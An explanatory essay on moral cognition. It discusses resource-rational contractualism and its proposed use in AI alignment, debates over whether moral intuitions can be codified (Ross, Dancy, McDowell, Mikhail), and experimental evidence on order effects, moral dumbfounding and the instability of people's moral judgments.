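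Dislike of unfairness may have a different history. Burr and Keeling suggest that selection favoured it because it helps group-living animals gain from cooperating, and they note that other primates also react badly to unfair treatment. If care for children, anger at unfairness and disgust at incest evolved for different reasons, they may not all approximate a single function. A program designed to compute what people approximate would then need several functions and a way to decide between them when they conflict.

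Evolution could also have shaped moral intuitions to approximate one thing rather than a patchwork. Jean-Baptiste André and colleagues, whose work Levine and colleagues discuss, argue that selection has pushed moral judgments in general, including those about ownership, authority, kin and supposedly harmless wrongs, towards Nash bargaining solutions. On this view, people approximate the outcome of bargaining in their moral judgments, although they have never bargained.

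Evolved instincts change too slowly to explain all of morality. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people accepted broad rules such as total isolation, and within months they worked out exceptions for small groups of friends and for taking off a mask to drink. Something faster than natural selection had to produce those exceptions. We can also explain where an intuition came from without knowing what a person is computing now, so an evolutionary explanation can be true alongside any of the other accounts.

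So it is hard to choose a target by showing that it fits our intuitions. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is Morality for?* that one could combine other moral theories with limited resources in the same way, including a consequentialism that assesses rules and motives as well as acts, or a mixture of several moral aims. A rule against stealing could be a less demanding substitute for an agreement, a calculation of welfare, or both.

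### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

If people choose a method by weighing effort against accuracy, they should rely less on simple rules when mistakes have worse consequences. Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 people in four groups of 50. Half read about a doctor with ten patients in a queue, where the first patient was never the sickest. Symptoms ranged from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version, but the gap between the first patient and the sickest was the same in both. The other half read about Hank, whom a stranger offers either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue.

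Each person rated how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule (treat patients in order, leave other people's doors alone) and how acceptable it would be to break it, from 1 to 7. Wu and colleagues also put each question 50 times to three language models. These are the average ratings, with low stakes before the arrow and high stakes after it:

| | Treat the first patient | Treat another patient | Refuse the money | Paint the doors |
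|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

People's ratings moved in the predicted direction on all four questions, and each change was statistically significant, though the drop for refusing the money was small. GPT-4's ratings changed significantly on three questions, Mixtral's on one and GPT-3.5's on none. GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the stories or did not give a number. When asked whom the doctor should treat first, GPT-4 always named the first patient, while people more often named a sicker one when the stakes were high. All three models are long out of date, so the results for people matter more.

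These results fit the theory, but they do not show that people changed their method. Someone who always compared the patients' needs might also think it is worse to make a gravely ill person wait than a moderately ill one, even if the gap in severity is the same. Someone who always imagined the neighbours' reactions might be more confident that those neighbours would agree for a share of $5 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a method from judgments alone is risky, and suggest limiting or extending the time people have to think.

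People also said how much Hank should give each neighbour if he accepted. With $5 million on offer, a distinct group gave the neighbours about half the money in total, or $250,000 each, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign of imagined bargaining. Ten separate bargains, each splitting a tenth of the money equally, would produce this result. If the stranger insisted on all ten doors or none, an equal bargain among the eleven people would give each about $455,000, leaving Hank with only 9%. The predicted split therefore depends on which negotiation people imagine.

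The footbridge case fits the theory less well. Most of Hauser's respondents kept to the rule against shoving people even though five lives were at stake. Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which moral process a person uses. He points to conflicts between people's decisions, their preferences for some kinds of judgment, and the lasting influence of model-free decisions. The actor in rehearsal is an example of the last of these, since the shove still feels wrong to her even though she has plenty of time to work out that it is harmless.

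People may also benefit from a reputation for keeping to rules. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield observe in *The third axis* that people need to find reliable partners before they can make effective agreements, and someone who would never push a friend off a bridge may seem a safer choice than someone who would first calculate whether to do it. The theory's proponents say in their response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), that the commentaries helped clarify its limitations and that they have revised parts of it.

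### Giving AI systems the same short cuts

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposed that AI systems should follow standards that people could agree on despite having different preferences. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, add that AI systems have limited time, data and computing power, and so should use the same range of substitutes for negotiation that people do. A system would apply a rule in ordinary cases, simulate a negotiation in unusual or important ones, and sometimes bring in the people themselves.

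They give one possible formula for the choice. The system picks the method m with the highest expected value of

(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × … × gain of person N) − cost of m

In the ten-token example, suppose a stored rule gives the first person three tokens, for a product of 42, and takes 1 unit of effort to apply. A simulated negotiation finds the equal split, for a product of 50, but takes 12 units. After effort is subtracted from the product, the rule scores 41 and the negotiation scores 38. If every token were worth ten times as much, both products would be a hundred times larger, and the negotiation would score higher, 4,988 to 4,199, because the larger stakes would justify the extra effort.

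But the negotiation also wins if we count the first person's gains in dimes instead of dollars. The products become 420 and 500, and the scores 419 and 488, though the situation hasn't changed. The equal split remains the best bargain whichever units we use, because changing them multiplies every product by the same amount. Once we subtract a penalty for computation, the ranking can depend on the units, so somebody would first have to put human welfare and computation on a common scale.

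Levine and colleagues also tried the idea on four language models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. In the 120 easy ones, it would benefit only the rule-breaker, and only slightly. The models received one of four instructions: simply answer, apply rules, simulate a negotiation, or first decide whether rules or a negotiation would suit the case better.

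Models told to apply rules wrote short answers and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both, but wrote the most. Letting the model choose gave results in between, and seemed to help the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. These results are good evidence that instructions can make a model put more effort into some cases than others, but weaker evidence about moral accuracy. Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves and took the contractualist solution as correct, so telling a model to find the outcome of a fair negotiation in effect told it how they would mark its answer.

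The proposal is attractive partly because a system could work out what a rule is for. If a town bans noise after 10 p.m. and every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party, a system that treats the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement could recognise the exception. It could also simulate the negotiation again as circumstances changed, and make the ban stricter or looser to match.

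*Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (2026), by Gabriel and Franklin, who both worked on the original proposal, recommends amending the theory to centre on impartial deliberation, both for choosing the principles that AI systems should follow and for guiding their moral reasoning without using too many resources. This could change the answers as well as the method. When the second person could get $4 without an agreement, the bargain gave that person six tokens and the first person four. Impartial deliberators would have to ask whether being able to walk away is a good reason to get more.

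## Why has nobody written down the rules behind moral intuitions?

People have written down plenty of moral rules, and many are good advice. But nobody has produced a set that someone without moral judgment could apply to reach the accepted verdict in every case. Morality is codifiable if such a set exists, and several philosophers have argued that none does.

### Considerations without a formula

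W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists seven basic duties: to keep promises, to make up for wrongs one has done, to repay kindness, to see that people get what they deserve, to help others, to improve oneself, and not to harm anyone. In Ross's theory, each duty always counts for or against an act, but other duties can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend may break the promise to help the victims of an accident.

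Ross gave no fixed ranking of the duties. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought one should keep the promise, but that a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He didn't say how much larger, and thought no general rule could determine this. He wrote, quoting Aristotle, that the decision rests with perception. A programmer who has Ross's list knows the inputs to the function but not how to combine them.

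Ross assumed that each consideration always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, denies even that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the strongest defensible version of particularism allows that there may be some moral principles, but holds that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on them and that they are at best crutches.

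In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Peter Levine gives two of Dancy's examples. It is usually good to return a borrowed item, but wrong to return it to a lender who stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but it would be regrettable to tell a Gestapo agent even the time of day. Dancy thinks that having borrowed the stolen item gives you no reason at all to return it, whereas Ross would look for a weak reason outweighed by a stronger one. The same can happen with reasons for belief. If a tablecloth looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the tablecloth is blue.

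A defender of principles can reply that Dancy picked the wrong features. Perhaps the reason for returning the item was always that it belonged to the lender. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar repair, in which "killing is wrong" becomes "killing is wrong except in self-defence". Particularists answer that the details of the case still determine the verdict, even when a principle gives the same one. That dispute hardly matters to a programmer, who only needs a principle that gives the same verdicts. But repaired rules often contain words like "entitled", as in "tell the truth to people who are entitled to it", and it takes moral judgment to work out who is entitled.

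### Why adding up the features can fail

Even if every feature always counted in the same direction, we would still need to know how features combine. The simplest assumption is that they add up. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued that a common method in moral philosophy depends on this assumption. To find out whether a feature matters, a philosopher describes two cases that differ only in that feature and compares the verdicts. James Rachels, for example, imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead for an inheritance. One drowns his cousin, and the other watches as his cousin drowns in an accident. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

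This follows only if the distinction between killing and letting die matters equally in every case. It might not matter at all when the motive is this vile, but matter a lot when the motive is to save five people. The value of a thing often depends on what it is combined with. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than apart.

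Suppose a programmer tries to score what Ana does with a colleague's bicycle, with negative scores for wrong acts:

score = a × T + b × P

T is 1 if Ana takes the bicycle and 0 if she doesn't. P is 1 if the colleague has said she may take it and 0 otherwise. In one case, Ana takes the bicycle without asking. The programmer wants a score of −10, so a = −10. In another, the colleague offers the bicycle but Ana walks home. There is nothing to praise or blame, so b = 0. If the colleague offers the bicycle and Ana rides it home, the formula gives −10 + 0 = −10, the same score as for theft, though nobody would object to what she did.

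Setting b to 10 would fix that verdict, but then Ana would get 10 points for any offer she didn't use. If slapping the colleague subtracts 8 points, she could turn down the bicycle, slap the colleague and still score +2.

Permission cancels the wrong of taking the bicycle, and the formula can express this only with an extra term, 10 × T × P, which applies when both features are present. If the colleague gave permission at knifepoint, the formula needs another term for all three features together. Twenty yes-or-no features make 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 combinations in all, counting single features, and any of these could need its own weight. Most probably don't, but nobody has a list of the combinations that do.

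A verdict can also change without an interaction of this kind. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then hears that it saved a life and judges it right, then hears that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. Adding simple weights can produce the same changes. If breaking the promise counts −5, saving the life +20 and the later deaths −60, the total goes from −5 to +15 to −45. So a verdict that keeps changing as facts are added is weak evidence against a formula. Cases like the stolen item and the borrowed bicycle are better evidence, at least against a formula that only adds.

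### McDowell's case against any code

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that no set of rules, additive or otherwise, could capture a mature moral outlook. He starts with a kind person, who reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness. This person must also notice when kindness to one person isn't the main issue, for instance when an act will upset one person but another has a right to it. Real kindness therefore involves a sense of fairness and, by the same reasoning, every other virtue. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all aspects of a single ability to see what a situation requires.

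McDowell thinks we can't explain this ability as deducing what to do from a general principle and a fact about the situation, because however carefully someone wrote the principles, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Suppose someone misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for friends, together with the fact that this friend needs comfort, explains the act. On another evening a different concern should take priority. McDowell holds that no ranking made in advance could settle which concern should take priority in every situation, and that a good person instead sees one of the facts as the one that matters.

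McDowell argues that the lack of a formula in ethics doesn't make moral judgment arbitrary. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which someone learns to "add 2", writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and insists that this is going on in the same way. Nothing the person had written earlier ruled this out, so McDowell concludes that people rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing even when they have a formula.

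This removes one reason to think there must be a code, but it doesn't show that there is none. "Add 2" is still a code, and a pocket calculator can apply it. McDowell's claim that moral codes always fail rests mostly on how implausible the alternative seems "to an unprejudiced eye". The poor record of proposed principles supports him. For example, Foot's principle about killing and letting die conflicts with the common intuition about Thomson's bystander at the switch. But a failed principle may only be incomplete, and sometimes the intuition is wrong, as Singer thinks it is in the footbridge case.

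### The pattern argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a more general reason to think that such rules exist. People learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new acts and mostly understand each other. If the acts that people call right had nothing in common that could be described without moral words, people could not use the examples to judge new acts. So there must be a pattern, and in principle someone could write a rule saying that acts that fit it are right.

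This argument is compatible with much of what Dancy claims. A feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, as long as the reversals follow a pattern, as they do when permission makes it no longer wrong to take a bicycle. The argument is mainly against the idea that morality is "shapeless", meaning that right acts have nothing in common in non-moral terms.

Two decades earlier, McDowell had described how teachers show a pupil what to do in a few cases, with a little explanation, and the pupil goes on correctly to new ones. He agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula that nobody can state. He suggests that teaching changes which similarities the pupil notices, and that it works because human beings share a nature and a way of life. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference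 Between Right and Wrong?*, likewise denies that learning from instances requires a kind of similarity that only a believer in principles could accept. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, maintains that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have given no compelling argument against shapelessness. The essay *Rules* adds that young chimpanzees and wolves learn a complex social order without a language to state its rules in.

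These replies show that a learner doesn't need to have a stated rule in mind, but they don't show that there is no pattern. A young wolf that behaves correctly in a new situation is responding to something about that situation. People learn about acts through ordinary facts, such as who took what from whom, and some process has to lead from those facts to the verdict. This holds even if people respond to rightness itself, as someone who thinks morality is shapeless could say.

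### How a pattern can be learnable but have no short statement

The formula for learning from examples in the discussion of virtue ethics suggests that both sides could be partly right, because the same rule can take very little information to convey to one audience and a great deal to convey to another. By that formula, a learner who considers a million possible rules needs about 370 examples to settle on one. The learner can then tell somebody else which rule it is with 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But this works only if the other person starts with the same list of candidates. Someone without the list might need a table giving the verdict for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no features.

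McDowell similarly argues that when people try to put a moral outlook into words, their generalisations are only approximate, and their examples come with an "and so on" that relies on the listener having already understood. People can teach each other morality from a few cases because they already agree about so much. Rules for someone without moral judgment would also have to state everything that people already agree on.

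Nobody has written down a "surveyable" standard for moral intuitions, to use a term from Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who has trained small neural networks to classify moral cases. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the term for a standard of limited length and complexity. People could learn a moral pattern that has no surveyable statement. The complexity-of-value thesis makes a related claim about human values in general.

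A trained neural network also poses a problem for the claim that morality can't be codified. It consists of a finite list of numbers and instructions for doing arithmetic with them, which a clerk with no moral sense could follow. If a network matched good human judges in every case, morality would technically be codifiable, although nobody could read the code and see why an act was wrong.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

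Most English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks, yet linguists have written down many of the rules. People's failure to explain their trolley verdicts is therefore weak evidence that no rules lie behind them. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) used this parallel to develop the most explicit rules yet proposed for moral intuitions. The theory borrows from the linguist Noam Chomsky and concentrates on Marr's question of what function the mind computes. It also holds that children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them, so some of that knowledge is probably innate. If so, a child would have fewer possible rules to consider when learning the rest.

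According to Mikhail, someone who hears a trolley story unconsciously turns it into a diagram of acts and their effects. In the footbridge case, the listener first works out the events and their order: the shove, the man's fall, the collision, the trolley stopping, and the five surviving. The listener next works out that the shove causes the fall and the collision stops the trolley, then marks the man's death as a bad effect and the rescue as a good one.

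The story may not mention anybody's intentions, so the listener infers them by assuming that people aim at good effects and try to avoid bad ones unless something suggests otherwise. The listener therefore concludes that the goal is to save the five. Whatever lies on the causal path to that goal is a means, and whatever branches off that path is a side effect. The collision with the man is a means, because without it the trolley would not stop. In the switch case, throwing the switch saves the five by turning the trolley away from them. The one man's death is a side effect, because the five would still survive if the side track were empty.

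Mikhail then needs only two rules, both familiar from law. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise forbidden act if its bad effects are not intended, its good effects outweigh them, and no better option is available. Together, the rules permit throwing the switch but not shoving the man. They also forbid Thomson's surgeon from cutting up a healthy visitor to save five patients, because the harm to the visitor is the means of saving them.

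The rules also predict the direction of a subtler result. In Hauser's second pair of stories, both about throwing a switch, fewer people allowed the act when the man's death was a means than when it was a side effect. People rarely mention this distinction, as we would expect if they applied the rule unconsciously.

The size of the difference is harder to explain. Mikhail's rules forbid using the man as a means, yet 56% of people allowed it. The verdicts in that pair differed by 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the original switch and footbridge cases. Something else about the footbridge case, perhaps the physical shove, must matter a great deal, either by itself or in combination with the man's role as a means. Subtracting 16 from 78 wouldn't reliably measure the shove's effect, because the two factors may interact.

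The grammar also leaves many difficult judgments to the listener. It requires the good effects to outweigh the bad ones but gives no scale for comparing them. Five deaths outweigh one, but it is less clear how many broken legs outweigh a death. The listener also has to decide whether consent given under pressure counts. The stories in the experiments state the relevant facts in a few sentences, whereas a witness to a real accident has to pick them out. And the two rules for trolley cases don't cover gratitude or broken promises. Mikhail presents the theory as a first step and describes the initial evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest. Even so, the trolley rules successfully codify intuitions about a small range of cases.

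### Programs with hand-written rules

Until programs could learn from large numbers of examples, people who wanted machines to make moral decisions mostly had to write the rules by hand. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, uses McDowell's argument to explain why this is likely to fail. A typical rule specifies an action for situations with certain features. For example, a care robot might have a rule to alert a patient's family if the patient refuses a medicine and could die without it.

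Whether the robot should do so depends on whether the patient is thinking clearly and whether the family is overbearing, among other things. The programmer could add a condition that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but the robot would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through tone of voice, how often they visit and countless other signs. Graff also argues that relationships have unique features, such as a shared history, which no general rule can mention. This conclusion seems hasty, because a unique history can still matter for reasons, such as an old betrayal, that also apply to other relationships. Still, it is plausible that nobody could list all these reasons in advance.

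Adding a rule after each mistake fixes little beyond that mistake. Programs that learn explicit rules from examples have the same weakness if people choose the features for them. Graff thinks hand-written rules could still work where we want decisions to be impersonal and the relevant features are few, as when doctors sort the casualties of a disaster. Not every public decision is like this. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Many had only made administrative errors. Some politicians and journalists partly blamed checklists and algorithms that left officials too little room to judge individual cases.

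Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, also doubts that anyone could write adequate formal rules, at least for autonomous weapons and driverless cars, because so many details affect what they should do. But his main objection applies equally to programs that learn. He imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go on treating his unconscious father. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise, and he follows its advice. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, because Adam cannot hand over responsibility for his own decision and because moral advice gets much of its authority from the life of the person who gives it. These are reasons not to rely on the app, but they don't show that its answers would be wrong. Sparrow's example assumes that the app can reproduce the experts' verdicts.

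### What remains open for programs that learn

Even if moral judgment can't be codified, a program might still learn it without anybody writing the rules down. Graff reports that Guarini trained a network on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and that it classified new examples with some accuracy. Later programs such as Delphi learned from far more judgments. Graff accepts that a learning program could in principle match or surpass good human judges, but doubts that anyone could know this in advance.

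A program may learn the wrong pattern. Suppose the care robot is trained to stop a forgetful patient from buying foods that contain gluten, which would make the patient ill. A person would understand that the point is to prevent illness. The robot might learn only to object to anything that looks like bread, and it would be right until a shop started selling gluten-free loaves. In terms of the earlier example, the robot started with a different list of candidate rules, and no training case included gluten without bread or bread without gluten.

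Graff adds that people can correct each other by explaining, drawing analogies or asking how somebody else would feel, but can correct a network only by retraining it on more examples. That limit no longer applies to the most widely used learning programs. A user can tell a language model that the loaf is gluten-free, or ask it to consider the patient's point of view, and it may give a different answer with reasons, though it is harder to tell whether those reasons produced the answer. One can test the robot's program more directly by giving it both a gluten-free loaf and a bowl of ordinary pasta and seeing which it rejects. But somebody has to think of the test, and new products and technologies keep creating situations that the training examples didn't cover.

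## How often do people's moral judgments contradict each other?

A program can learn a pattern from people's moral verdicts only if those verdicts are reasonably consistent. If the same person calls an act right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, no rule based only on the act can match both answers.

Apparent contradictions in a person's moral judgments can arise in four ways. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks Ines which of two patients should get the only available kidney. She may find the choice so close that her answer varies randomly, and pick one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday. She may be swayed by an irrelevant feature, and tend to favour whichever patient the researcher describes first. She may change her mind after deciding that years spent waiting should count for more than she had assumed. Or her principles may conflict, if she believes both that doctors should ignore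 a patient's past and that a murderer should not get a kidney ahead of a nurse.

A researcher who wanted to learn Ines's views would have to handle each kind of contradiction differently. Asking her many times and taking her most common answer removes random variation, but it removes the effect of order only if the researcher also varies the order. If she has changed her mind, the researcher should use her latest answers. More answers will not settle a conflict between her principles, because she would have to limit or give up one of them.

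### Order and wording

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that people were more willing to divert a trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one, although the facts were the same. The order of the dilemmas also changed people's answers in one series, where all the dilemmas were of the same kind, but it had no major effect in two others.

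Order also affects the judgments of professional philosophers, even though most of them already know the trolley cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, compared philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three. The order of the cases even seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of those who read the switch case first later agreed that using a death as a means is worse than causing one as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the push case first. When the experimenters also reordered a second pair of cases, the gap grew to 70% against 28%.

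A larger study followed in 2015, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the switch case and one other, either the push or a version in which someone pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. The scale ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). These are the average ratings:

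| | Rating when the case came first | Rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The order of the stories affected judgments of the switch case most. People who had just condemned a push or a drop tended to judge the switch more harshly, but people who had accepted the switch still condemned the push. Schwitzgebel suspects that a wish to be consistent is part of the cause. If he is right, people who try to make their own two answers agree end up disagreeing with people who read the same stories in the other order.

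Among people who rated both the switch and the push, 24% gave them the same rating when the switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. Each person saw only one order, so these figures don't show that any individual contradicted themselves. But they suggest that at least roughly one person in five would have answered differently if they had seen the stories in the other order.

Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Expertise did not help either, as 26% of professors specialising in ethics rated the two cases alike when the switch case came first and 56% did when it came second. The earlier finding that order affects principles did not replicate. This time 59% of philosophers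 accepted the principle about means and side effects after one order and 62% after the other, so the evidence that order shifts verdicts is much better than the evidence that it shifts principles.

The same participants also read about a disease that was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but would otherwise save nobody. Half the versions gave the number who would die instead of the number who would be saved. Among philosophers whose first such problem gave the number of deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those whose first problem gave the number saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

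These answers could be consistent if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. But people who read it this way should have kept to that reading when they saw a second problem with the opposite wording, and their answers instead moved towards an even split. Experts on framing effects would also presumably know that the researchers meant exact numbers.

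In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann write that studies have confirmed that moral philosophers are subject to order effects. They tested five known biases themselves and found that ethicists shared some of them but had a slight advantage over other people in some cases.

People's moral judgments can change with the wording of a question without contradicting each other. *Wording effects in moral judgments* reports that people judging 15 short stories were more likely to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". These words mean different things, and a person can consistently think an act is wrong but that nobody deserves blame for it. A program trained on a mixture of such answers would still conflate these judgments unless it kept track of which word each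 question used.

### Large numbers and comparisons

If each life matters, saving more lives should matter more. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets over oil ponds to keep migrating birds from drowning in them. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by a tenth. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people imagine a single bird soaked in oil, and that their payment reflects how they feel about that image.

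Economists have argued about this study ever since, partly because Exxon funded it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when surveys of this kind could help determine how much the company owed for damage to nature. Critics such as Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who went by the percentages could reasonably have considered the three problems about equally serious. Many other surveys have found that people offer more when more is at stake, though often not in proportion.

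An offer of money is also an imperfect measure of a moral judgment, because a household that can spare $80 cannot offer $8,000, however much it cares about birds. And since each group saw only one number, they may well have offered more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000 if they had seen both.

Comparing cases side by side can reverse people's judgments. In an experiment published in 2002 by Cass Sunstein, Kahneman, David Schkade and Ilana Ritov, people acting as jurors decided how much a company should pay as punishment. In one case, a child suffered moderate burns because a firm had not made its pyjamas fire-resistant enough. In the other, a bank's dishonest dealings had cost another bank $10 million. The dishonest bank received the higher penalty when each person judged only one case, but the pyjama maker did when people judged both.

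This probably happens because people compare a single case with others of the same kind. Moderate burns are not especially bad as injuries go, but $10 million is a lot to lose to fraud. People consider whether a burned child matters more than a bank's money only when they compare the two cases directly. Many people will trust the answers from the direct comparison more because they take more into account, but a comparison can also exaggerate the most visible difference between two cases. A program trained on single verdicts and one trained on pairwise comparisons, which ask which of two options is preferable, could therefore learn opposite rankings from the same people.

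### Verdicts without reasons

Moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a verdict they cannot justify, seems to show a conflict between principles. The best-known example comes from an unpublished 2000 study by Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. In one of its stories, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said this was wrong. They mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and when the interviewer pointed out that the story excluded both, many kept to their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it.

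Such a person seems to accept three claims that cannot all be true:

1. An act is wrong only if it hurts somebody.
2. What Julie and Mark did hurt nobody.
3. What Julie and Mark did was wrong.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman replied in 2015 that most people don't accept all three. Many of their participants did not believe the story's assurance that the siblings would come to no harm. Others thought incest is wrong in itself, which contradicts the first claim. Once Royzman and colleagues set aside everyone who endorsed one of these reasons, almost no dumbfounded people remained. It seems reasonable to doubt the story's assurance, since in real life nobody could promise at the time of the decision that nothing will go wrong.

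In 2020 Cillian McHugh and colleagues objected that agreeing with a reason on a list doesn't show that the reason produced the verdict. They excluded only people who had also mentioned the reason unprompted, and found dumbfounding again. They also tested whether people applied the reason about possible harm consistently when judging other activities, and few did. So a fair number of people probably do reach verdicts they can't derive from any principle they hold. McDowell would insist that this isn't in itself a contradiction, but it becomes one if they also claim that only harm makes an act wrong.

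### The same question on different days

Most of these experiments compare one group of people with another. Measuring how often individuals change their own answers requires asking them the same question more than once. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise*, using choices between imaginary kidney patients.

Eight features described each patient: number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add, alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight, hours per week the patient could work afterwards, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. In each session, which took about 22 minutes, participants chose between two patients 60 times. They could take part in up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three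 sessions, out of 1,410 who started.

Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that people would not recognise the repeats. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In one of these, the first patient had waited seven years, had no children, was of normal weight and had a 5% chance of rejecting the kidney. The second had waited three years, had two children, was underweight and had a 2% chance of rejection. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

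On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so 34% of the time over six showings, rather than 50%, because whichever answer comes up more often counts as the usual one. So people were far from guessing, even on the hard comparisons, but they were not very reliable. A person who picks the same patient 90% of the time will give two different answers on two showings 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18).

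People changed their answers more often when the choice was closer by their own standards, which Keswani and colleagues estimated from each person's answers to the other comparisons. Changes were also more common among people who considered more features, and in comparisons on which people disagreed. We would expect these results if people's judgments varied randomly around fairly steady values, because a small variation can change a close choice but not a lopsided one.

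To look for real changes of mind, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in each session and checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions about new patients. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split people at the median of each measure. The 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both stable relied on few features, and on fewer as the sessions went on. The 153 whose answers and models were both unstable relied on many, and the importance they seemed to give each feature shifted considerably between sessions.

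It is hard to know how much of that shifting reflected real changes in people's values. A model fitted to 60 answers will vary somewhat even if the person's values stay fixed, and more so if their answers are noisy. The strong correlation (0.65) between the two kinds of stability is consistent with this explanation. Also, because people were divided at the median, half of them count as unstable on each measure, however stable people are in general.

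Instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on most of one person's answers and tested it on the rest, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable in both respects than for the group stable in both. For a language model trained on everybody's answers, the gap was 5 points, though that model made more mistakes in every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable people also got worse as more time passed after training. Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If somebody departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a program that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

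Researchers can't tell from choices alone why people's judgments changed. Someone who considers fewer features by the fourth session may be tired, or may have worked out what matters. A program should probably ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but the two can look identical in the data. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

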